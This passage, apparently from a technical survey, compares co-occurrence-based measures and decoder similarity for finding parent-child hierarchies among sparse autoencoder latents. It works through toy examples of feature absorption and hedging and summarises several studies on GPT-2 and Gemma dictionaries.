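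The token-level condition is stricter, because a parent that fires on every token where its child fires must also fire in every block where its child fires, but the reverse doesn't hold. The token-level condition is also closer to the idea that one concept is a kind of another. However, it can miss a broad latent that fires elsewhere in the same passage, such as one for legal text that is active mainly on punctuation while a narrower one is active on "plaintiff".

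A longer window also makes coincidences more common. Li and colleagues report results for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an L0 of 41, so the average latent fires on roughly 0.25% of tokens. If its firings were scattered at random, it would fire at least once in about 47% of 256-token blocks, since $1-0.9975^{256}\approx0.47$. A latent's firings tend to bunch together in real text, which lowers this figure, but chance coverage is still far higher than for single tokens. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens would fire in almost every block and so appear to cover almost every other latent.

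Coverage also depends on the threshold for firing. Cao and colleagues' formula counts any activation above 0, whereas Li and colleagues count only those above 1. Suppose that in the 1,000-token example the parent's activation is between 0 and 1 on 20 of the child's 50 tokens. With a threshold of 1, coverage drops from 1.0 to 30/50 = 0.6 if the child's activation is above 1 on all 50 tokens. But if the child's activation is also below 1 on those 20 tokens, they no longer count toward its total, and coverage stays at 30/30 = 1.0.

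A low activation threshold risks counting noise. In one case, faint activations of a latent for times and dates made it look like the parent of a latent for American political parties. A high threshold can remove real but weak firings. Activation strengths also have no common scale across models or autoencoders, so a threshold of 1 may be strict in one dictionary and lenient in another.

### Comparing coverage with the parent's base rate

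If a dense latent fires on 20% of tokens, it will also fire on about 20% of the tokens where any unrelated latent fires, so a coverage of 0.2 is no evidence of a relationship. The chance level can be higher for masked cosine similarity. If both latents always fire at a constant strength, the expected score is about √0.2 ≈ 0.45, which is above the original cut-off of 0.4. The expected score is lower if their strengths vary.

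One correction is to divide coverage by the parent's base rate:

$$\frac{P(\text{parent fires}\mid\text{child fires})}{P(\text{parent fires})}$$

The ratio is 1 for independent latents and 1.0/0.25 = 4 for the parent in the running example. Its maximum is 1 divided by the parent's base rate, so a parent that fires on 20% of tokens can score at most 5, while one that fires on 0.1% can reach 1,000. Choosing the parent with the highest ratio would therefore favour the rarest latent that fires whenever the child does, and a near-copy of the child could score higher than a true parent. Subtracting the base rate instead gives 0.75 in the example, on a scale that is easier to compare across parents.

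Neither correction removes a dense latent whose coverage is well above chance. In a Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues found one that fired on 20% of test tokens, had no clear meaning, and fully covered most of the interpretable latents that were not dense. Full coverage is five times the 20% expected by chance, so comparing it with the base rate makes the link look strong.

Chance also matters more when the child is rare in the sample. If the child fires only three times, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens has a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of firing on all three by coincidence. Among 1,000 such children, it would appear to be the perfect parent of about eight. Requiring a minimum number of firings reduces this problem but excludes the rarest latents from the tree unless the researcher processes more text.

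### The feature-families algorithm

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a full procedure for using co-occurrence to find hierarchies within one dictionary. Its autoencoders work on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each embedding is a single vector representing an entire abstract, so a latent fires on a whole abstract, and two latents co-occur when the same abstract activates both.

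The procedure begins by discarding latents that are hard to interpret. One language model writes a label for each latent after seeing the five abstracts that activate it most, along with some that don't activate it. A second model uses the label to predict whether the latent fires on other abstracts. Only latents whose predictions score at least 0.8 on two measures of accuracy remain. The rest of the algorithm has six steps:

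1. Count the abstracts on which each pair of latents fires, which gives a symmetric matrix $C$.
2. Divide each row by the number of times that row's latent fires. Entry $(i,j)$ becomes the probability that latent $j$ fires when latent $i$ does.
3. Remove entries below 0.1.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents without loops and makes the total weight of the links as large as possible.
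5. Point each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often.
6. Start from each latent with no incoming link and follow the arrows downwards. Every latent reached in this way belongs to the same family.

The researchers then remove the parents, rebuild the spanning tree and look for finer families, for three rounds in total. They treat two families as duplicates if the Jaccard similarity between their sets of latents is above 0.6.

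Suppose a latent for galaxies has a link of 0.9 to one for spiral galaxies and 0.8 to one for galaxy clusters, and these two narrower latents have a link of 0.3 to each other. A spanning tree can't contain loops, so the algorithm drops the weakest of the three links. If the galaxy latent fires most often, both remaining links point away from it, making it the parent of the other two.

Step 2 leaves each pair with two values, but a spanning tree needs one. In the 1,000-token example, the values are 1.0 and 0.2, and the paper's main text does not specify how to combine them. Taking the larger value would give the overlap coefficient, which readily attaches rare latents to dense ones. Taking the smaller would bring back the penalty for different base rates. A child that fires on fewer than a tenth of its parent's abstracts would then fall below the 0.1 cut-off, even if the parent fires on every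 abstract where the child does.

Step 5 also does not guarantee that each latent has a single parent. If a rare latent sits between two frequent ones in the spanning tree, both links point towards it and it joins two families. The output has no loops, but it is not always a tree in the strict sense.

O'Neill and colleagues expected children to fire often with their parent and rarely with each other. They measured this with the ratio of parent-child to child-child co-occurrence. They also asked a language model to write one description for each family and tested how well the description predicted which abstracts would activate the family. The table's last column gives the share of latents in families that scored at least 0.8 on both accuracy measures.

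| Field | Latents in dictionary | Parent-child to child-child ratio (median) | Latents in well-predicted families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Computer science | 9,216 | 1.22 | 41% |

The astronomy families are roughly hierarchical, as expected. But in the largest computer science dictionary, children fire together almost as often as they fire with their parent, even though it has the highest share of latents in well-predicted families. A family can evidently have a clear common theme without being a hierarchy.

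Even a high ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm always makes the more frequent latent the parent. If a parent fires five times as often as each of its children and they all fire independently, the ratio will be five by chance. The ratios would be more informative if they were reported alongside the values expected from the base rates.

### Hubs, spokes and the reasons latents co-occur

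In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested whether latents fire independently. They counted firings on single tokens in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with an activation threshold of 1.5 for GPT-2. For each pair, they compared how often the two latents fired together with the product of their base rates. Many pairs fired together much less often than independence would predict, and a smaller number fired together more often.

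To find groups, they linked latents by Jaccard similarity and removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 members. This left most latents without any links. For Gemma, they first had to exclude special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, because many latents fire on that marker, which created strong but meaningless links between them.

They chose Jaccard similarity partly to give less weight to pairs in which one latent fires wherever the other does. This makes sense for finding groups of latents that work together, but a parent latent is defined by firing wherever its child does. Their graphs are therefore more likely to link latents with similar base rates than to link a broad concept to a rare special case.

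Some of the groups nevertheless look like small trees, with one latent, the hub, linked to several others, the spokes. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, seven spokes each respond to one day of the week. Their hub fires together with a spoke when the day has no space before it, rather than representing days of the week in general. It can do this because GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a leading space. When examined without its spokes, the hub looks like another latent for Tuesday.

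The hub does not fire on all of Monday's tokens, so its coverage would be low and it would fail a strict test for a parent. Other hubs in the same layer separate "-ist" from "-ism" and "German" from "Germans". These structures are hierarchies only in shape, because the hub adds a detail that applies across the spokes.

A group in layer 12 of Gemma, which responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity, more closely resembles a parent with children. The hub is labeled "one of" but fires in every case, while the spokes distinguish "one of five", "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" spokes fire together, the phrase is typically something like "most of". Their relative strengths track the amount, with a stronger "some of" spoke going with "many of" and a stronger "all of" spoke with "almost all of".

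Clarke and colleagues call this composition, meaning that several latents together express something that none expresses alone. In a dictionary for the same layer with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80, a similar group had more separate categories, so the effect may partly depend on how many latents the autoencoder can use at once.

The researchers distinguish composition from ambiguity, in which latents for alternative meanings fire together because the text does not settle which meaning applies. A group of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small responds to "how". Phrases such as "how difficult this issue is" and "How did you guys meet?" mainly activate different latents, while "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activates several. In a group from Gemma, different latents fire for possessives depending on whether the owner is a named person, a person in a general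 role such as a plaintiff, or an object. Intermediate cases again activate a mixture. The researchers suggest that the mixtures reflect the model's uncertainty, but they infer this from firing patterns and did not test it with an intervention.

Neither explanation makes one latent more general than the other. Two uses of "how" are alternatives, so they would be siblings in a feature tree. "Some of" and "all of" would be siblings too, although they fire together whenever the text means "most of". Co-occurrence can therefore create links between branches. A rule that children of one parent should rarely fire together would also reject some meaningful groups.

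Grouping by co-occurrence also leaves out latents that seem to belong in a group. In the first layer of Gemma, one group covers number words from "two" to "ten" but omits the latent for "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find a direction in activation space for number words. The "one" latent matched that direction better than any other latent, yet it rarely fired with the rest of the group. The group for months in GPT-2 also omits the latent for May, although the dictionary contains it.

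Groups became smaller and co-occurrence rarer as dictionaries grew, perhaps because larger dictionaries have room for combined latents like the earlier one for blue squares. Clarke and colleagues suggest that nested co-occurrence might still reveal the rules a model uses to classify things. In their hypothetical example, latents for peaches and plums fire with both "fleshy fruit" and "large pit", while latents for grapes and tomatoes fire only with "fleshy fruit". As with any tree built within one dictionary, this would work only if the broad latents remain alongside the narrow ones.

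## How far the two measures agree

Decoder similarity and co-occurrence do not have to agree. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs every activation perfectly, two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse. Activation similarity, the paper's measure of co-occurrence, is the cosine between two latents' activations across all inputs. It is 0 when the latents never fire together and 1 when their activations are proportional.

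The two measures can disagree. Suppose two latents have the same decoder vector, for Monday, but one fires only in English text and the other only in French. Their encoders can separate the two cases because other parts of the activation indicate the language. The latents would have the highest possible decoder similarity but never fire together. Conversely, suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions always appear together and at the same strength. Latents for them would always fire together, although sparsity training would tend to merge them into one.

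A decoder vector can match a concept's direction even when its latent hardly ever fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that under TopK, other latents may outscore that latent almost every time the concept appears. How closely the two measures agree therefore has to be tested on trained dictionaries, and only a few studies have done so.

### Topics within one dictionary

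Li and colleagues clustered a single dictionary by each measure and compared the results. They used about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 50,000 documents from The Pile, a collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. They took one passage of up to 1,024 tokens from each document and split it into 256-token blocks, for at most four blocks per document and 200,000 in total. They counted how often each pair of latents fired in the same block and converted the counts into each of their five co-occurrence scores.

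Li and colleagues formed groups with spectral clustering, which treats the scores as link strengths in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The researcher chooses the number of groups. They call the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. To find out what each lobe responds to, they ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block.

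Clustering the latents into two lobes by phi, the correlation between two latents' firing patterns, separated code and mathematics from English prose. Adding a third lobe mainly split the English latents into one group for chat and other dialogue and another for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five scores. In a two-dimensional map of the decoder vectors, each lobe occupied its own region, even though the clustering had not used the vectors.

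They tested this impression in two ways. The first was to cluster the latents again, this time by decoder similarity, and calculate the adjusted mutual information between the two clusterings. Mutual information measures how much knowing a latent's group in one clustering reduces uncertainty about its group in the other. Some reduction occurs by luck, so the adjusted version subtracts the amount expected by chance:

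$$\frac{I(U,V)-E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right)-E[I]}$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are the clusterings, $I(U,V)$ is their mutual information, $E[I]$ is the average mutual information for random clusterings with the same group sizes, and $H$ is the entropy of a clustering. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a latent's group before we know anything else. The result is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

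In the second test, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder vector. They trained it on 80% of the latents and tested it on the other 20%. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each lobe, so that always guessing the larger lobe would not score well.

Phi matched geometry best on both tests. To compare the results with chance, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the decoder clusters in the first test and replaced the decoder vectors with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from these baselines.

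### Why 954 standard deviations can be weak agreement

A distance in standard deviations shows how confidently we can rule out chance. It depends on both how closely the clusterings match and how many latents there are. With 16,000 latents, agreement between clusterings varies very little by chance.

Li and colleagues plot their scores without printing the values, but the chart axes allow rough estimates. The chart for the 954 result has axis marks up to 0.06, which puts the adjusted mutual information between 0.06 and 0.08. The other chart suggests a balanced accuracy of about 0.8, against 0.5 for random vectors. Guessing between two lobes would give 0.5, so both tests probably used the two-lobe division.

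The figure of 954 standard deviations gives much the same estimate. For two unrelated divisions of $N$ latents into two groups, $2N$ times the mutual information approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose standard deviation is √2. With $N$ = 16,384, the standard deviation of the mutual information is √2/32,768 = 0.000043. Dividing this by ln 2, the entropy of a division into equal halves, gives 0.000062, so 954 standard deviations amount to about 0.06. The same agreement in a dictionary four times as large would be about 3,800 standard deviations from chance.

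A score of 0.06 means that if both clusterings divide the dictionary into equal halves, they place about 64% of latents on matching sides, compared with 50% by chance. This is a real association, but predicting one clustering from the other would still be wrong for about a third of latents. Finer clusterings are also far from full agreement. The chart that compares all five scores covers up to about 1,000 clusters, and its scale ends below 0.3.

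The classifier does better because it is trained on the lobe labels of most of the latents and can use whichever direction in 2,304 dimensions best separates the lobes. Clustering by decoder similarity uses no labels, and its main division may follow something other than topic. The decoder vectors therefore contain more information about topic than their cosines do. A tree built from decoder similarity uses only the cosines, so the first test better indicates what the tree would capture.

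Both baselines are also easy to beat, because shuffling labels or drawing random vectors removes every relationship. For example, some of the agreement could come from firing frequency if common latents tend to cluster together under both measures.

Li and colleagues also compared the measures on individual pairs of latents, which is closer to what building a tree requires. For each latent, they found the nearest neighbours by decoder similarity and calculated the phi coefficient for each pair. Closer neighbours had higher phi coefficients than more distant ones or randomly chosen latents, though the pattern was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. One possible reason is that many latents in the earliest layers respond to a single token, and two words can have similar vectors without tending to appear in the same documents.

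### Near-copies in two dictionaries

Leask and colleagues report much closer agreement between the measures, but for a narrower set of pairs. They compared latents from two GPT-2 dictionaries, of 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on layer 8. For pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, a linear fit on decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity (R² = 0.87), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93. This supported their choice of decoder similarity, which takes less compute, for stitching.

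The cut-off at 0.5 excludes most of the possible pairs. The two dictionaries form about 1.18 million pairs, and even if every latent in the larger one had ten counterparts above 0.5, those would make up only 1.3% of the total. Most of the rest are presumably unrelated. But the cut-off also excludes the pairs for which a second measure would be most useful, such as the latent for "make sure" and its nearest neighbour.

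Pairs of nearly identical latents probably account for part of the high R². Leask and colleagues plotted each latent's similarity to its best match in the smaller dictionary and found a cluster with very high similarity and a long tail of weaker matches. Two copies of the same latent will score close to 1 on both measures, and a dense group of such pairs can produce a high R² even if the measures agree less closely for other pairs.

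The result also may not hold within a single dictionary. Separate dictionaries each have to reconstruct the activation on their own, so if two dictionaries each have a latent for "with", both latents will fire on that word. Within one dictionary, a second copy would add to L0 without adding information, so training favours having only one of them fire. Latents with high decoder similarity could then have little or no co-occurrence, as in the example of the English and French latents for Monday.

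Agreement can also vary with the text, because activation similarity depends on the text while decoder similarity is fixed after training. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five small dictionaries on a model of children's stories, changing only the random starting weights, and matched their latents by activation similarity. The average mismatch was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. About a third of the difference came from changes in the activation similarities, and the rest from changes in how much each latent contributed. The effect was small, and the researchers could not distinguish the overall difference from zero in three larger models, with ten dictionaries for each.

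### Comparing the tokens around each latent's firings

A third study, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026), appears to find almost no agreement beyond chance. It clustered 2,048 latents from a GPT-2 Small dictionary twice, once by decoder similarity and once by a measure it describes in terms of co-occurrence. The two clusterings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.002. This index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of latents belongs together, corrected so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means identical clusterings.

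However, the co-occurrence in this study is between tokens, not latents. For each latent, the researchers selected the 30 most frequent tokens in the text around its stronger activations. They built a graph with these tokens as nodes, and linked two tokens if they appeared together at least three times. They compared the graphs using a variant of the Weisfeiler-Lehman method, which describes each node by its surroundings. Each node starts with a label based on how often its token co-occurs with others, and over three rounds the label becomes more like its neighbours' labels. Two graphs are similar if they end up with similar collections of labels.

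This comparison ignores which tokens the nodes stand for. Latents for French prose and Spanish prose could have very similar graphs even though they share few tokens and rarely fire together. So a low match score with decoder clusters is not evidence that latents with similar decoders do not co-occur.

The graph clusters also agreed little with clusters from a simpler comparison of the same kind of token counts (index 0.030). They agreed somewhat more with clusters based on lists of frequent tokens (0.208). The graph method may therefore produce unusual groupings, whichever method it is compared with.

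Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues also tested whether clusters matched rough token categories, such as symbols and letters. They labelled each latent with its most frequent category and calculated purity, the share of latents whose label matches the most common one in their cluster.

| Clustering method | Overall purity | Purity of mainly alphabetic clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
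| Decoder similarity | 0.754 | 0 |
| Lists of frequent tokens | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The zero means that decoder similarity produced no cluster in which alphabetic latents were the largest group. Its overall purity was 0.754, but putting all the latents in one cluster would have scored about the same, because about three quarters of them had the label for symbols. The graphs produced one cluster in which alphabetic latents were the majority, though only just over half of its members were alphabetic.

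The study also used artificial text, about 79,000 tokens generated from templates for code, web addresses, emails and several languages. Decoder similarity might organise latents by meaning in ways that counting letters and punctuation marks cannot detect. The study gives some evidence that decoder vectors do not capture patterns in the surrounding text, but it does not measure how far the two ways of linking latents agree.

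### Where parents and children fall

The evidence suggests that the two measures agree closely for near-copies of a latent in different dictionaries and weakly for broad topics within one dictionary. Parents and children fall between these cases because they are less alike than two copies of a latent, but their relationship is much more specific than a shared topic.

The agreement for near-copies can disappear quickly when a latent splits into narrower ones. In a simple model from Suvorikova and colleagues, a broad latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrow latents in another. All have the same decoder vector, and each narrow latent fires on its own part of the broad latent's inputs, at the same strength as the broad latent. The activation similarity between the broad latent and a narrow one is then $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the narrow latent's share of the broad latent's total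 squared activation. This similarity is 0.71 for two equal parts, 0.45 for five, and 0.1 for 100. Decoder similarity remains 1, and so does coverage, since the broad latent fires wherever a narrow one does.

In practice, a child's decoder vector usually differs from its parent's. This difference also lowers their decoder similarity and can bring it below 0.5, outside the range for which Leask and colleagues report their R².

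Agreement about topics is too coarse to identify a latent's parent. Each half of a two-lobe division contains roughly 8,000 latents, so knowing that a latent that fires on years belongs with code and mathematics still leaves thousands of candidates. Co-occurrence counts over blocks of 256 tokens don't narrow these to latents that fire on the same tokens as the child.

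## Why the two measures disagree about parents and children

If a child's decoder vector leaves out its parent's meaning, the parent latent has to fire as well, so the pair has high coverage but little decoder similarity. Absorption puts the parent's meaning into the child's decoder vector. The parent latent can then stay off when the child fires, so the pair has high decoder similarity but little or no coverage.

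### One parent and one child

The latents for numbers and years from the 1,000-token example can show this exactly. Numbers appear on 250 tokens, 50 of which are years. Let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction for "number" and $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction for whatever distinguishes a year from other numbers. The activation is $\mathbf{u}$ on an ordinary number, $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ on a year, and zero everywhere else. Chanin and colleagues study absorption in a toy model with the same frequencies. The similarities and coverages below are calculated from these vectors, not measured.

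At least two dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly:

| | Clean dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's encoder vector | $\mathbf{u}$ | $\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}$ |
| Parent's decoder vector | $\mathbf{u}$ | $\mathbf{u}$ |
| Child's encoder vector | $\mathbf{v}$ | $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{v}$ |
| Child's decoder vector | $\mathbf{v}$ | $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$ |
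| Activations on an ordinary number | parent 1, child 0 | parent 1, child 0 |
| Activations on a year | parent 1, child 1 | parent 0, child 1.41 |
| Decoder similarity | 0 | 0.71 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0 |

When the input is a year, the parent's score in the absorbing dictionary is $(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v})\cdot(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})=1-1=0$, so the parent doesn't fire. The child fires with strength √2, and √2 times its decoder vector is $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$, the whole activation.

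Changing the threshold can't fix either measure. In the clean dictionary, the parent and child decoder directions are no more similar than those of two unrelated latents, and in the absorbing one, the parent and child fire together less often than two unrelated latents would. Someone who knew which kind of dictionary they had could choose the right measure, but a single real dictionary can contain both kinds of pair.

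In the absorbing dictionary, the cosine between the two encoder vectors is −0.71, while the cosine between the two decoder vectors is 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use this kind of asymmetry to detect absorption and even recover hierarchies, but warn that it could have other causes. The earlier two-dimensional example showed the same pattern without any hierarchy.

### Why training favours absorption

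The absorbing dictionary is sparser. Over 1,000 tokens, the clean dictionary has 300 firings, 250 by the parent and 50 by the child. The absorbing one has 250, because only one latent fires on each year. The L1 penalty also falls, since the activations add up to about 271 instead of 300. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so nothing in the training objective favours the clean dictionary.

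With TopK, the absorbing dictionary's advantage appears in the reconstruction error instead. If *k* is 1, the clean dictionary can use only one of its two latents on each year, which leaves a squared error of 1, while the absorbing dictionary still has no error.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed that training produces this solution. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on four concepts with perpendicular directions. When the concepts occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the absorbing arrangement for that pair, while the other two latents still learned one concept each. A BatchTopK autoencoder with no L1 penalty learned the same pattern on 12 concepts.

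### Partial absorption

A child can also absorb only part of its parent's meaning. Suppose its decoder vector is proportional to $\mathbf{v}+\alpha\mathbf{u}$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully absorbed). The parent then has to supply only the remaining $1-\alpha$ on each year, and the decoder similarity is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

| $\alpha$ | Parent's activation on a year | Total activation on a year | Decoder similarity | Coverage |
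|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 |

Each step towards full absorption lowers total activation, and therefore the L1 penalty, so training can move there gradually. Decoder similarity also rises gradually, but coverage stays at 1 until the parent stops firing altogether. At intermediate levels of absorption, both measures can identify the pair. This range shrinks if a latent has to exceed some minimum activation to count as firing. With a minimum of 0.3, coverage would drop to 0 once $\alpha$ passed 0.7.

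Partial absorption appeared when Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the parent concept. A fully absorbing child latent always adds the parent's direction in the same proportion, so it can't match this variation, and the parent latent fired weakly to make up the difference. With both concepts at strength 1, the child latent's activation was 1.27 and the parent's was 0.22. These values fit the formula with $\alpha$ at about 0.78, which implies a decoder similarity of about 0.62. When the parent concept's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent switched off.

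Coverage in this case depends on how often the parent concept is strong enough to need correcting. If its strength is normally distributed with the reported variance of 0.1, the parent latent would fire on about three quarters of the child's tokens.

In another version, the child concept occurred without its parent 5% of the time. When both concepts were present, the parent latent's activation was 0.67 and the child's was 1.05, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.32. Coverage would be 0.95 and decoder similarity only about 0.3. The small departure from a strict hierarchy discouraged full absorption, which made coverage the more useful measure.

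### Siblings and combined concepts

Absorption also makes siblings' decoder vectors more similar. Suppose the dictionary has latents for years and percentages, with distinguishing directions $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$, and no token is both a year and a percentage. If each child absorbs the parent, their decoder vectors are $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The similarity between these vectors is 0.5, compared with 0 without absorption, even though the two latents never fire together.

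While the parent latent exists, it is closer to each child than the child's sibling is. But if every number is a year or a percentage, the parent latent has no inputs left to fire on, and training can give it another use. Each child's nearest neighbour is then its sibling. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this kind of outcome for punctuation, with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

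The dictionary might also absorb the parent into only one of the children. If the year latent includes "number" and the percentage latent doesn't, decoder similarity links only the year latent to the parent, and coverage links only the percentage latent. Each tree is then missing a child, and the omission isn't visible in either tree.

A dictionary with too many latents can produce the geometry of absorption even when the concepts have no hierarchy. In one toy experiment, an autoencoder with eight latents trained on four independent concepts used a spare latent for a combination of two concepts. When this latent fired, the latents for the two individual concepts did not. On both measures, the combination latent has the same relationship to each of those two latents as an absorbed child has to its parent.

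A latent that is similar to two others may be a combination of them, or they may be its parent and grandparent. In a chain of three absorbed levels, $\mathbf{u}$, $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt{3}$, the last latent has a similarity of 0.82 to its parent and 0.58 to its grandparent. The parent and grandparent have a similarity of 0.71 to each other, whereas the parts of a combination can be perpendicular.

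### A parent from a smaller dictionary

Both measures work better when the parent comes from another dictionary, because a child in the large dictionary can't silence a latent in the small one. Suppose every number is one of three equally common kinds, and no token is more than one kind. A small dictionary has a single latent for all of them. To keep the squared error as low as possible, its decoder vector points towards the average of the three activations:

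$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{small}}\propto\mathbf{u}+\tfrac{1}{3}(\mathbf{v}_1+\mathbf{v}_2+\mathbf{v}_3)$$

The large dictionary has one latent for each kind, with the decoder vector $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}_i)/\sqrt{2}$. The similarity between the broad latent and any of the narrow ones is

$$\frac{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}\,\sqrt{2}}=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\approx 0.82$$

The broad latent fires on every number, so coverage is 1 and both measures link all three children to the right parent. With *n* children instead of three, each child's decoder similarity to the parent is $\sqrt{(1+1/n)/2}$, which always stays above $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

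The result depends on the large dictionary having no separate latent for numbers in general. If it has one and each child stores only $\mathbf{v}_i$, the broad latent's similarity to the children drops to 0.29, while its similarity to the large dictionary's general latent is 0.87 and coverage is still 1. Absorption can also occur in the small dictionary. If it has a latent for years as well as one for numbers, the number latent may not fire on years, and a year latent in the large dictionary will be a near-copy of the small dictionary's year latent.

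### Absorption in trained dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in latents that track the first letter of a word, because the correct letter is known for every token. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 responds to tokens that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires on that token instead.

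Ablating latent 1085, which means setting its activation to zero and measuring the change in the model's output, tests whether it carries the information about the letter. On a prompt asking for the first letter of "short", ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent did. This effect almost disappeared when the test was repeated after removing the part of the latent's decoder vector that lies along a linear probe for "starts with S", which shows that the narrow latent had absorbed the broad concept.

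The geometry is much less clear than in the toy case. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

If the two latents share only the probe direction, their decoder similarity is about 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.07. If latent 1085 has absorbed a multiple of latent 6510's whole decoder vector, the similarity is about 0.12/0.6 = 0.20. The best of 16,384 random matches would reach about 0.09 in a space of this size. Both estimates are below the stitching threshold of 0.4 used for Gemma, so decoder similarity would probably miss this parent. Coverage would miss it too if latent 6510 does not fire on the other variants of "short".

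The toy value of 0.71 assumes that the parent's direction and the child's own part have equal length. For latent 1085, the child's own part would have to be 5 to 14 times as long. This is plausible, because a latent for a single word has to represent the word's meaning and grammar as well as its first letter. The absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found usually had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so "short" is typical for this task. But spelling may be an unusually small part of a word's representation, and a parent such as "number" might account for more of its child's vector.

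To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues searched for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main first-letter latents fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest and a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some for Llama and Qwen models. Rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries.

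The true rates are probably higher, because this test doesn't count partial absorption or cases in which several latents share the parent's meaning. The test also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, the model has moved information about the letter to a later token, so ablating a latent on the original word has little effect.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes another kind of mixing, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few latents for all the concepts mixes parts of the missing concepts into the latents it has.

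With numbers and years again, suppose there is only one latent. Using the pure direction $\mathbf{u}$ would miss $\mathbf{v}$ on all 50 years, for a total squared error of 50. Tilting the decoder vector slightly towards $\mathbf{v}$ reconstructs years better and ordinary numbers a little worse. If the latent's activation is the dot product of the input with its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$, the best direction maximises

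$$200\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u})^2+50\,\big(\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})\big)^2$$

The solution is about $0.97\,\mathbf{u}+0.23\,\mathbf{v}$, which reduces the error to 38. The ratio of the two parts is 0.24, close to the ratio of about a quarter found in a trained autoencoder of this kind. Increasing the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because years are already numbers and adding some of $\mathbf{v}$ to the encoder doesn't make the latent fire on more tokens.

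In absorption, the parent's encoder vector gains a negative component of the child's direction, while its decoder vector gains none. Hedging adds a positive component of the child's direction to both vectors. Sparsity causes absorption, and reconstruction error causes hedging.

Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy, so it makes decoder similarity partly measure co-occurrence. When two concepts tended to appear together, a single latent mixed them if the sparsity penalty was low. When they tended to appear separately, the latent included a negative part of the concept that had no latent of its own. Two decoder vectors in a narrow dictionary can therefore be similar because both include a third concept that often occurs with their own, even if neither of their own concepts is a broader version of the other.

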